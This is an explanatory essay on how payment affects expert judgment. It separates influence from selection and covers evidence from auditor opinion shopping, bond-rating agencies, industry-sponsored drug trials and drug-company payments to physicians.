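Experimenters can assign commissions and roles at random, but outside the laboratory, payers choose whom to pay and experts choose whom to work for. A company's paid experts may favour it because the money changed their minds, which is influence, or because they already agreed with it, which is selection.

### The same gap from different causes

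Let P be the average opinion of the paid experts and U the average opinion of the unpaid ones. Let P₀ be the opinion the paid experts would have held if nobody had paid them. Then

P − U = (P − P₀) + (P₀ − U)

Here P − P₀ is influence and P₀ − U is selection. A survey can measure P and U, but nobody can observe P₀ directly.

Suppose 100 experts rate a drug from 0 to 100, and the manufacturer pays half of them as consultants. The numbers are invented.

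| | Pure influence | Pure selection |
|---|---|---|
| Paid experts, if nobody had paid them (P₀) | 50 | 60 |
| Paid experts, actual rating (P) | 60 | 60 |
| Unpaid experts (U) | 50 | 50 |
| Gap (P − U) | 10 | 10 |

With pure influence, everyone initially rates the drug 50, and the fee adds 10 points. With pure selection, the manufacturer finds the 50 experts who already like the drug and pays them to give talks, and the fee changes nobody's mind. Survey results would be the same in both cases.

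If a regulator bans the fees, the average rating across all 100 experts falls from 55 to 50 under pure influence but stays at 55 under pure selection, although the public may hear less from the enthusiasts. Selection also does not show which group is right about the drug.

Many published comparisons do not distinguish influence from selection. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. Company money may have affected the results, or companies may pay the whole cost when they expect a favorable result.

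### A biased opinion from unbiased experts

A payer can get a slanted opinion even if every expert is honest and right on average. Suppose a business is worth $100 million and its owner wants a high valuation. The owner asks five appraisers for estimates and uses only the highest. The appraisers' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10 million.

The highest estimate is x standard deviations above the truth when one appraiser's estimate is at x and the other four are lower. The probability density of this is 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴, where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve below x. Averaging x over this density gives about 1.16, so the owner gets an average valuation of $111.6 million from an appraiser who did nothing wrong. The highest estimate would average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth with two appraisers and 1.54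 with ten.

The tilt is smaller if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, because the payer then has less disagreement to exploit. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the tilt falls to 0.82 standard deviations. It is also smaller if the payer has to choose before seeing the opinions, as a company does when it appoints an auditor. A payer whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' actual estimates gets half the original tilt, or 0.58 standard deviations.

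Ambiguous questions make this worse because honest experts disagree more about them, which gives the payer a wider range of sincere answers to choose from.

### Companies that shop for auditors

In opinion shopping, a payer looks among honest experts for the one whose opinion is most favorable. Early American studies concluded that companies could not do this with auditors, because a new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the old auditor's last one. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), the accounting researcher Clive Lennox argued that this was the wrong comparison. Even if the new auditor's opinion is no better than last year's, it may be better than the one the old auditor would have given this year.

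After finding opinion shopping in Britain, Lennox applied the same method to the United States in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002). He used each company's finances and previous audit opinion to estimate its chance of an unfavorable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it hired a new one. The difference between the two estimates predicted what companies did in 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. In 142 of the dismissals, or 17 percent, the switch lowered the estimated chance of an unfavorable opinion, by 18 percentage points on average. In the rest it raised the chance by an average of 1.7 points, so a simple average over all the dismissals mostly hides the shopping.

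Lennox counts all 142 as opinion shopping. That is a broad count, since a company that switched to save on fees could have ended up with a more lenient auditor by luck. But these dismissals came on average 49 days before the accounts closed, compared with 105 days for the others, and later in the year a company would have a better idea of what its auditor was going to write. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, approved 38 percent of these dismissals and 65 percent of the others.

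The method shows that these companies benefited from switching, but not why the new auditors were more lenient. The auditors may have honestly read the accounts differently, or they may have wanted to please a new client. Some shoppers may also have had good reason to leave. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* examines American companies that moved between offices of one audit firm. The successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings of failure, and they reported higher-quality earnings than companies that did not shop.

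Estimates of how common opinion shopping is depend heavily on the sample. The American Accounting Association describes a study of financially distressed companies in which an estimated 57 percent shopped for a favourable audit opinion. Of these, 16 percent received a warning from their auditors that they might not survive, compared with 28 percent of the others. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully between audit firms but not between partners.

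### Bond issuers and rating agencies

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how likely the bonds are to be repaid. In rating shopping, a company approaches several agencies and publishes the ratings it likes. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how lenient each agency usually was toward each company. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the lenient agencies, especially if they had only one rating, and companies often delayed the less favorable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but buyers partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields.

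Agencies may also loosen their standards to keep business, a form of influence that economists call rating catering. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested catering against shopping using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage other debts into layers of different risk. Layers with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than layers with only one top rating. If agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had only shopped, the layers with two top ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies.

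Data on 716 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) include the assumptions each agency used. The agencies often disagreed about the risk but gave the same rating anyway. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more of a CDO to be rated AAA, the top grade, than S&P's model did, S&P rated about 7 percent more of it AAA than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted by 3.5 percent. Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they probably did not reflect good information that the models had missed. This is strong evidence of influence on the agencies, but it does not show that the analysts believed the ratings.

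Shopping also makes catering profitable. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

European regulators later required at least two ratings for such securities. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 European securities from 1998 to 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer treated identical ratings from different agencies as a sign of risk, which suggests that they worried less about catering, though the financial crisis may have caused this change rather than the rules. Signs of shopping remained. A two-rating rule would leave some shopping in place because an issuer can still get three ratings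 and publish the best two. With independent normal errors, the average of those two is 0.42 standard deviations too favorable, half the bias from publishing only the best of three.

### Drug trials that favor the sponsor

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Yet they did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at concealing who received which treatment.

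One explanation is that sponsors choose the question. Suppose a company's drug helps 50 percent of patients, a placebo helps 30 percent and the best rival drug also helps 50 percent. The company tests its drug against the placebo and reports a 20-point benefit. A university tests it against the rival and reports no difference. Both results are correct, but anyone who counts favourable results will find more of them among company-funded trials. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

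In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) removed this advantage by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor. Oostrom also confirmed that companies test better drugs and choose weaker rivals, so a comparison that ignores the choice of drugs mixes the effect of that choice with the effect of sponsorship.

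Most of the remaining 49 percent seems to come from unpublished trials. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if their results were good, while for unsponsored trials the link was weak. A company that publishes its best trials is selecting favourable results, like the owner with five appraisers. Oostrom estimated that about four trials took place for every one in her data. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she could find, including them would remove about 90 percent of the effect. That figure depends on strong assumptions and has a wide margin of error, but the effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

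Selection probably doesn't explain everything. In the Cochrane review, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. Choosing a convenient question or hiding a bad trial would not cause that mismatch, which suggests that people described their findings too favourably, knowingly or not.

### How researchers isolate influence

To measure influence, researchers must estimate P₀, the opinion that paid people would have held without the money. Each method of estimating P₀ relies on an assumption.

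Random assignment, as in the experiment on forensic experts, relies on chance to make the paid and unpaid groups alike before anyone is paid. This works well in large groups if few people drop out. But it measures only how money influences the people who signed up for the experiment. Real payers may look for experts who are easy to sway, and money would then influence the experts they pay more than it influenced the participants.

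If researchers cannot assign payments, they can follow the same people before and after a payment. Suppose a group of physicians prescribe a drug 20 times a month on average before its manufacturer buys them lunch and 23 times afterward, while physicians who got no lunch go from 10 to 12. The gap between the groups is 11 prescriptions after the lunch, but it was already 10 before. The paid physicians rose by 3 and the others by 2, so the estimated effect of the lunch is 1 extra prescription a month.

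This comparison assumes that without the lunch, the paid physicians' prescribing would have changed as much as the unpaid physicians' did. The assumption would be wrong if sales representatives visited physicians who had just started to see more patients with the relevant disease. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) compared trends before the payment and found that prescribing by paid and unpaid physicians had been changing in parallel. That makes the assumption more believable, but it doesn't rule out another change at the same time as the payment.

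Researchers can also use an outside shock, an event that changes payments for reasons unrelated to the judgment they are studying. Carey and colleagues describe an earlier study that used hospital bans on drug sales representatives. This assumes that the bans affect prescribing only by stopping the payments. That is doubtful if the representatives also brought useful information, because the bans stop that too. The estimate then reflects the effect of the whole visit, not just the meal. It would also be misleading if hospitals introduced the bans while tightening their prescribing rules.

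### Why the remedies differ

Ethics training might help someone whose judgment has become biased, but the five appraisers have no bias to correct. Even if they all took a course on conflicts of interest, the owner would still pick the highest estimate. Better technical training or stricter valuation rules could help by reducing honest disagreement. Halving the spread of their errors would halve the expected overestimate, from $11.6 million to $5.8 million.

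Selection also becomes less harmful if the public can see every opinion the payer asked for. A buyer who knows that the owner consulted five appraisers can discount the highest figure. Griffin and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which rating shopping does no damage once issuers must disclose all the ratings they requested. Agencies in the model are assumed to rate honestly, so such disclosure would not fix catering, which can inflate all the ratings at once.

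Assigning experts at random stops the payer from choosing a favorable one. It does not help if all the available experts lean the same way because people with other views left the profession. It also does not stop influence after the assignment, since a client who pays the expert directly can still offer more work or delay the fee. The randomly assigned forensic experts leaned toward their supposed client even without that pressure. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, combined random assignment with payment from a central pool, among other changes, so that factories could not choose their auditors or withhold the auditors' pay.

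## Auditors: whether the fee or the client relationship shifts judgment

In an ordinary audit, the same client pays the auditor and works with them, so it is hard to tell whether the fee or the relationship affects the auditor's judgment. Reforming how auditors are paid would help only if the fee contributes to the bias.

### Auditors judging borderline accounts

The E-Settle experiment was the second of three that Moore and colleagues reported in 2010. In the first, they gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one case, a sporting-goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships for $1.28 million and counted all of it as income that year. Half the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and the other half read that they were advising an outside investor. They all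 decided whether to accept the company's accounting and what the right figures were.

Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. This difference, 0.4 cases out of five, is statistically significant (p = .037). The auditors' own figures also favored the company more when they worked for it, but the paper's statistics for this result don't match. It reports a p-value of .081 and an F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, of 4.07. With that many participants, an F of 4.07 corresponds to a p-value of about .046, which would be significant. The printed averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.4 and a p-value of about .07 if the two groups were the same size, so the paper is probably right to conclude that this result falls short of significance.

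These auditors were unusually wary. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts, whereas auditors in practice approve the vast majority. Their wariness may have made them stricter with the client and narrowed the gap.

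There was no neutral group, so some of the gap may have arisen because the auditors advising an investor were especially strict. An investor deciding whether to buy has good reason to fear inflated accounts. The company was imaginary and nobody earned anything by pleasing it, so a fee can't directly explain the difference.

*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* also suggests that who hires the auditor matters. In its experiment, experienced Big Four auditors were more lenient toward aggressive reporting when they used a checklist, and the effect was stronger when the company's management had hired them than when an independent audit committee had. The committee is part of the same company, so the difference is hard to attribute to who paid them.

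Moore and colleagues also varied whether auditors worked out their own figures before or after judging the company's, but the order made no difference. Earlier research had suggested that people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make it themselves, so Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had recommended that auditors make their own assessments instead of just approving the client's.

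### Changing the pay but not the client

Under the simple model of convenient belief, a larger financial stake should produce more bias. The E-Settle experiment tested this by paying agents in three ways. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a commission. Agents for the seller earned 50 cents for each million dollars of the sale price, and agents for the buyer earned 50 cents for each million dollars by which the price fell below $30 million. The rest received $3 plus whatever their client chose to give them afterward, up to $10, which imitated the hope of future business.

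The type of pay affected what agents told their clients. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they suggested made the valuation more extreme. But the $7.8 million gap between the two sides' private judgments did not vary significantly with the type of pay. Moore and colleagues concluded that accountability to a client influenced private beliefs more than money did.

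Like the interns in the theft case, the agents in the third experiment were biased without a financial stake. Every agent received a flat $9, yet sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

The conclusion that money adds nothing is much less certain. The E-Settle experiment divided 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, with about nine in each. Given how much their answers varied, changing the type of pay would have had to shift the gap between the two sides by roughly $8 million for the effect to be statistically significant. That is as large as the whole gap, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect of pay.

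Moore and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that money may even keep people's private beliefs from shifting to match a report they slanted. Someone who slants a report for a bonus can explain the slant by the bonus, while someone without that excuse may have to start believing the report.

If the agents had corrected for all the bias they knew about, most of the gap between the two sides would have remained. In the E-Settle experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private figure by $0.89 million. The paper reports an actual bias of $2.9 million, although their average of $17.6 million was $3.6 million above the experts' figure. Agents on both sides together acknowledged about 13 percent of the gap in that experiment and about a third in the next.

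The third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about topics such as their home towns and hobbies. The relationship made no significant difference to the agents' private figures.

This result is also unclear. Agents who never met their client leaned toward the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for those who did. Both that difference (p = .11) and the $1.4 million lean itself could be due to chance, so meeting the client may matter, even if a short chat adds little. A few minutes of conversation also cannot show how years of working together affect judgment.

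### Fellow auditors and expertise

King objected to the 1997 claim because auditors have colleagues as well as clients. In his game, a student playing a manager could steal 48, 70 or 88 percent of an investor's money. Another student, playing an auditor on a fixed fee, had to guess which. A low guess led to a cheap but weak audit, which was the best choice only if the manager stole the minimum. Auditors learned how much the managers had stolen only after 18 or 19 rounds.

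When managers could not communicate, auditors made the trusting guess 42 percent of the time. In another version, managers first played five practice rounds where they could build a reputation for honesty at no cost. They could then send a message before each round promising to steal the minimum. The share of trusting guesses rose to 68 percent, and the share of rounds in which managers stole the maximum rose from 46 to 62 percent.

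King then formed some of the auditors into a group. They wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together, and they knew the group would learn who had incurred the highest damages. When managers courted these auditors in the same way, trust reached only 48 percent, not significantly different from the original 42 percent.

King says that the group neutralized the bias, but "offset" is more accurate, because the managers' overtures still raised trust among grouped auditors from 31 to 48 percent. Being in a group made auditors warier in general, including when they had less reason to be. Without the overtures, grouped auditors made the trusting guess 31 percent of the time, while their managers stole the minimum 41 percent of the time. Each version also had only 11 pairs.

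The experiment also lacked the usual conflict of interest. Its auditors lost money if they trusted a dishonest manager, whereas a real auditor who goes along with a client may keep the account, so King's result is better evidence about misplaced trust than about financial bias.

An auditor's colleagues may also want to keep the client. Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group was supposed to hold the firm's auditors to high standards, but according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Auditors can usually guess easily what a client wants, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that people examine their own reasoning more critically when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't easily guess.

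Expertise may also help. In a laboratory experiment by Guiral, Rodgers and colleagues (2015), European auditors decided whether to warn that a company might not survive. Expertise reduced their unconscious bias. In particular, auditors with experience of this task were less afraid that the warning itself would contribute to the company's failure.

In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, neither age nor years of auditing made a difference. The two results are compatible if practice at a specific judgment helps and general seniority does not. However, researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, so the experienced auditors may have differed from the less experienced ones in other ways.

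### Consulting fees and warnings of failure

Outside the laboratory, researchers often study going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns of significant doubt about whether a company can stay in business. The decision takes a lot of judgment, and clients may argue that a warning will worsen their difficulties. If fees bias auditors, those who earn more from a struggling client should warn less often. Most of these studies look at fees for non-audit services, such as consulting, because they give the auditor an extra reason to keep the client happy.

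The best-known American result comes from *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002), which found no significant association between going-concern opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or the two combined. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) examined 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, and likewise found no significant link between non-audit fees and going-concern warnings before the bankruptcies.

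Other studies disagree. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, review eleven studies of going-concern opinions from the United States, Britain and Germany. Three found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were higher, and eight found no overall link. One of the three used American data from 2004 to 2006, and its researchers showed that their results differed from earlier work because of the later period, not their method. None of the eleven found more warnings where fees were higher, as one might expect if higher fees reduce warnings by too little for many studies to detect.

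Geiger and colleagues' study covers 1,791 Australian companies from 2004 to 2013, nearly all of them in financial difficulty. Auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings, as regulators would fear. But their opinions were also more accurate, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed failures. This fits the accounting profession's argument that consulting teaches auditors about a client's business.

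Auditors who know their clients better can give fewer warnings because they are better informed rather than more lenient. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 struggling companies are going to fail. One group of auditors issues warnings about 30 companies, including 6 of the 10, so it gives 24 false alarms and misses 4 failures. Another group knows its clients better and issues warnings about only 20, including 7 of the 10, so it gives 13 false alarms and misses 3 failures.

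A drop in warnings therefore doesn't show bias by itself, and greater accuracy doesn't prove that consulting helps. Companies that can still afford consultants may be easier to assess, or healthier in ways the researchers' financial data don't capture. In that case, their auditors would give fewer warnings and make fewer mistakes even if they learned nothing from the consulting.

The Australian data also offer little support for relying on expertise. Auditors who specialized in a client's industry were generally no more accurate than others as non-audit fees rose, and there was little evidence that they gave more or fewer warnings. This result doesn't contradict Guiral and colleagues, because an auditor can know an industry well without having judged many companies close to failure.

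These studies compare larger fees with smaller ones. They cannot show whether being paid by the client biases auditors, because clients paid all the auditors in them. If working for a client is enough to cause bias, as the E-Settle experiment suggests, all the auditors could be biased to a similar degree, and the size of the fee would not predict their opinions. The size of the fee would also not predict their opinions if none of them were biased.

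The studies also measure what a company pays the whole accounting firm. As Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out, a large firm may not need any one client, but the career of the partner in charge can depend heavily on one account. Two clients that pay the same fee could therefore put very different pressure on the people making the decision.

### When bond issuers began to pay

To test the effect of who pays, researchers need a case in which the payer changed, as it did in credit ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

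Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That increase lowered a company's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974.

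Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out many other explanations, such as a stronger economy, which should have raised both agencies' ratings. The increase was also limited to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, measured in the published version (2012) by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This is better evidence than the audit fee studies that the source of payment matters, although it concerns rating agencies, not auditors.

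Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, attributes the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found to better information rather than bias. He argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to private information. He found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors.

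Better information could raise the average rating, especially if companies share good news faster than bad. But ratings can become more accurate and more biased at the same time. Suppose an agency's ratings are unbiased on average and their errors have a standard deviation of one category, so the average squared error is 1. Inside information then reduces the standard deviation to 0.8, but the wish to please issuers adds 0.2 categories to every rating. The average squared error falls to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, even though the ratings are now biased upward.

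Bonsall's finding weakens the case for bias without ruling it out. It would help to know whether, after the switch, defaults rose among bonds with a given S&P rating relative to bonds with the same rating from Moody's. If the higher ratings reflected only better information, there should have been no such rise. Even a clear answer would not show whether S&P's analysts believed the higher ratings or knew they were being generous.

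### How small accommodations could add up

The experiments measure a single judgment, but auditors may work with a client for many years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure that leads professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without noticing. In their example, an auditor goes from tolerating a borderline practice to hiding a clear violation over four years. A modest bias of the kind Moore and colleagues measured could lead an auditor to tolerate the borderline practice in the first place.

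The theory relies on people's tendency to stick with a course of action to justify their earlier decisions, which makes honesty harder each year. People also often gamble to avoid a sure loss, so an auditor may prefer the distant risk of a severe penalty to losing income and standing now.

Some evidence suggests that past opinions influence new ones. *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?* describes experiments in which the previous year's audit report swayed auditors' current assessment, whether that report was favorable or unfavorable. The same tendency could keep a strict auditor strict, so it does not by itself explain why auditors drift toward the client. Explaining the drift also requires a steady pressure in one direction, which the client would provide.

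Moore, Tetlock and colleagues predict that ethical lapses will usually develop gradually and rarely suddenly, because a sudden jump is harder to justify to oneself. Their theory would be doubtful if a representative sample of audit failures showed that auditors often approved a clear violation without first making smaller concessions. It would also be doubtful if auditors who had just taken over a client, and so had no earlier decisions to defend, approved escalating violations as readily as long-serving auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which audit quality declined as the relationship between auditor and client lengthened, but research on whether mandatory rotation improves audits is mixed.

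When the SEC held hearings in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that sincerely biased auditors would never write one. Unbiased auditors wouldn't either, so the lack of such a document is not a good test of whether auditors are biased.

To test whether small concessions lead auditors to approve serious violations, researchers would need to follow many auditors who had just made a small concession and compare them over several years with similar auditors who had refused one. If both groups were equally likely to approve a serious violation later, the small concession would not have been the cause. Tracing a famous scandal back to its small beginnings is not enough, because auditors make borderline decisions all the time and investigators will probably find some in the history of any failed audit.

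## Physicians: how drug company payments change prescribing

Auditors depend on clients for their fees, but physicians who accept something from a drug company usually get a lunch, which most of them could easily do without. American law forbids companies to pay physicians for prescribing a drug, but it leaves gifts, consulting fees and speaking fees largely unrestricted (Newham and Valente, 2022, *The Cost of Influence*). Since August 2013, companies have had to report most of these payments to a federal database called Open Payments. Researchers match the reports with the prescriptions that physicians write under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans.

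### What companies give, and to whom

More than 95 percent of the payments from 2013 to 2015 that Carey and colleagues studied were for food, and these averaged $16 each. The rest, mainly for education, consulting, speaking and travel, averaged $1,239 and accounted for most of the money. NEJM Journal Watch reports that between 2014 and 2019 companies made 5.5 million payments to about 26,000 cardiologists, roughly 70 percent of those in the United States. Each received an average of about 35 payments a year.

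A meal usually comes with a visit from a sales representative, who describes the drug and answers questions. The representative may also leave free samples, which do not appear in Open Payments. Studies of payments therefore mostly measure the effect of the whole visit.

In Washington, D.C., health care providers who accepted gifts in 2013 wrote an average of 892 prescriptions, compared with 389 for those who accepted none, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Raw comparisons like this can overstate the payments' effect, because companies track prescribing and send their representatives to busy physicians. In Carey and colleagues' data, physicians who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more of it, by value, than physicians who never received one.

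Targeting can also hide an effect, because a company has the most to gain from physicians who have many suitable patients but rarely prescribe its drug. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch?*, studied how cardiologists prescribed two brand-name cholesterol-lowering statins, Pfizer's Lipitor and AstraZeneca's Crestor. In 2011, the promoted drug had an average market share of 3.3 percent among cardiologists who accepted meals from its maker and 3.6 percent among those who did not. These shares are similar, but the researchers estimate that without any meals, the median share would have been about 3 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second. If so, the meals brought low prescribers up to the level of their colleagues.

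### Prescribing before and after a first payment

To deal with targeting, Carey and colleagues used an event study, which lines up physicians by the month of their first payment for a drug and tracks how much of that drug they prescribe before and after that month. The data cover 574 drugs and a random fifth of patients with Medicare drug coverage.

Physicians began prescribing more of the promoted drug in the month they were paid. Spending on the drug was 5.2 percent higher over the first six months and 7.6 percent higher over the first year, then fell toward its old level. The number of patients taking the drug rose by only about 2 percent, since the extra spending came mainly from expensive drugs. Payments of $20 or less had almost the same effect as payments in general.

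An increase of this size makes the visits profitable. Carey and colleagues estimate that a visit costs the company $213, including $18 for the meal and other gifts. Physicians received an average of 2.8 payments for the drug in the first year, so the company spent about $600 on each and gained about $3,050 in sales. The researchers call this calculation speculative because it leaves out many important factors or measures them imprecisely.

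*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024; Journal of Public Economics, 2025) used the same approach for cancer drugs that physicians administer themselves, following more than 20,000 physicians from 2014 to 2018. Spending on the promoted drug rose by about 4 percent and stayed higher for about ten months. After a physician's first payment for any cancer drug, spending on all cancer drugs rose by 8.9 percent and the number of patients receiving them by 6.3 percent.

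These physicians already had a financial reason to choose expensive drugs. Medicare reimbursed them at 104.3 percent of a drug's average sales price, so a costlier drug generally brought in more money. This incentive existed before and after the visit, so it can't explain the sudden rise, but it means the study does not compare prescribing with and without a conflict of interest.

Newham and Valente studied diabetes drugs in northern New England from 2014 to 2017. They used machine learning to group physicians with similar patients, practices and locations, then related differences in payments to differences in prescribing. On average, payments raised prescriptions of brand-name drugs by 4.8 percent. Estimates for individual physicians ranged from about 2 to 11 percent and were highest for those with many patients whose subsidies covered most of their drug costs. The estimates were unrelated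 to the total amount a physician received.

*The cost of influence* (2024) estimates that each dollar given to a physician added $23 to drug costs. A 2023 draft of the paper estimated $30. The ratio is high partly because the gifts are small. The median paid physician received three payments a year, worth $30 in total, so even a small change in prescribing is large by comparison. The ratio also leaves out the representative's time, which costs the company far more than the food.

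### Meals and the rules at a nearby hospital

Grennan and colleagues compared cardiologists across the country instead of following physicians over time. They used differences in free meals that resulted from rules at medical centers where the cardiologists did not work. Some academic medical centers restrict gifts and sales visits. When a large center has strict rules, companies have less reason to send representatives to the area, so cardiologists who work elsewhere in the area also get fewer free meals. The data covered about 12,000 such cardiologists in 2011 and 2012.

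Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of cardiologists get meals in areas with strict centers and 60 percent do in areas with lenient ones. Cardiologists write an average of 108 prescriptions for the promoted drug in the strict areas and 112 in the lenient ones. If nothing else differs between the areas, the 20-percentage-point increase in the share of cardiologists who get meals produced the 4 extra prescriptions per cardiologist. Meals therefore add 4 / 0.2 = 20 prescriptions for a cardiologist who gets them, on top of the 100 they would have written without any.

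The actual method is more complicated because it lets the effect vary between physicians. A relationship that included meals raised prescribing of the promoted statin by about a third for the average cardiologist (Grennan and colleagues give both 32 and 34 percent). Companies seem to know which cardiologists will respond. The estimated increase was 54 percent for those they chose to feed and 8 percent for the rest. For about 95 percent of the cardiologists who got no meals, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

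### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates of a 4 to 8 percent rise and a rise of a third may both be correct, because they measure different things. The event studies measure what happens after a physician's first payment in at least a year, while Grennan and colleagues estimate the difference between having a standing relationship with a company and having none. Suppose a physician who would otherwise prescribe a drug 100 times a year prescribes it 105 times after a first lunch and 130 times after years of regular visits. An event study would find an effect of 5 percent, and a comparison with no relationship would find 30 percent.

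The number of visits makes this plausible. Grennan and colleagues cite figures from the early 2000s that have Pfizer visiting each physician it targeted about ten times a year to discuss Lipitor, and AstraZeneca about seven times to discuss Crestor. That is around three times as many contacts as the average physician had in the first year of Carey and colleagues' study. The cancer study also left out the physicians whom companies paid most often, because they never went a year without a payment.

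The drugs differ too. Grennan and colleagues argue that physicians prescribe statins too rarely, which leaves more room for prescribing to increase. A cancer specialist may have fewer additional patients who are suitable for a drug.

But the larger estimate also depends on the riskier assumption that the medical center's rules affect nearby cardiologists only through their contact with companies. In the invented example, suppose physicians in the lenient areas would have written 2 more prescriptions anyway, perhaps because they trained in a culture that preferred new drugs. The true effect would then be 10 prescriptions instead of 20. Grennan and colleagues' results held up when they controlled for many features of physicians and regions, but they couldn't control for unrecorded attitudes.

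Physicians also copy one another. Carey and colleagues cite research on blood thinners in which about a quarter of the total effect of payments came from colleagues who had received nothing. Such copying would make event-study estimates too low, because some of the unpaid physicians in the comparison group would also be responding to the payments. It could make the regional estimate too high, because physicians in areas with many meals respond to their colleagues' meals as well as their own.

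The statin estimate has also changed a lot between versions. In *Physician-Industry Interactions* (2018), an earlier draft of the same work, Grennan and colleagues put the average effect at 73 percent, more than twice the current figure. The evidence is therefore strongest for a rise of several percent when a company begins to visit a physician. Ending a long relationship probably has a larger effect, but its size is uncertain.

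### Are patients worse off?

Drug companies defend the visits as a way to keep busy physicians informed about new treatments. If the visits do inform physicians, prescribing should change because of what physicians learn, and patients should benefit.

When a drug's patent expires, patients can get the same molecule as a cheaper generic, which offers a test of whether physicians put the company first. Carey and colleagues examined five major drugs that lost their patents, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Physicians who had received payments for the brand moved their patients to the generic at least as quickly as those who had not.

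This is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass because companies mostly stop promoting a drug as its patent runs out, so the physicians were no longer getting lunches for it. State laws also let pharmacists substitute the generic unless the physician or patient objects. Carey and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite. It used a physician's distance from a company's headquarters to predict payments, and found that payments shifted physicians toward the branded version of the same molecule.

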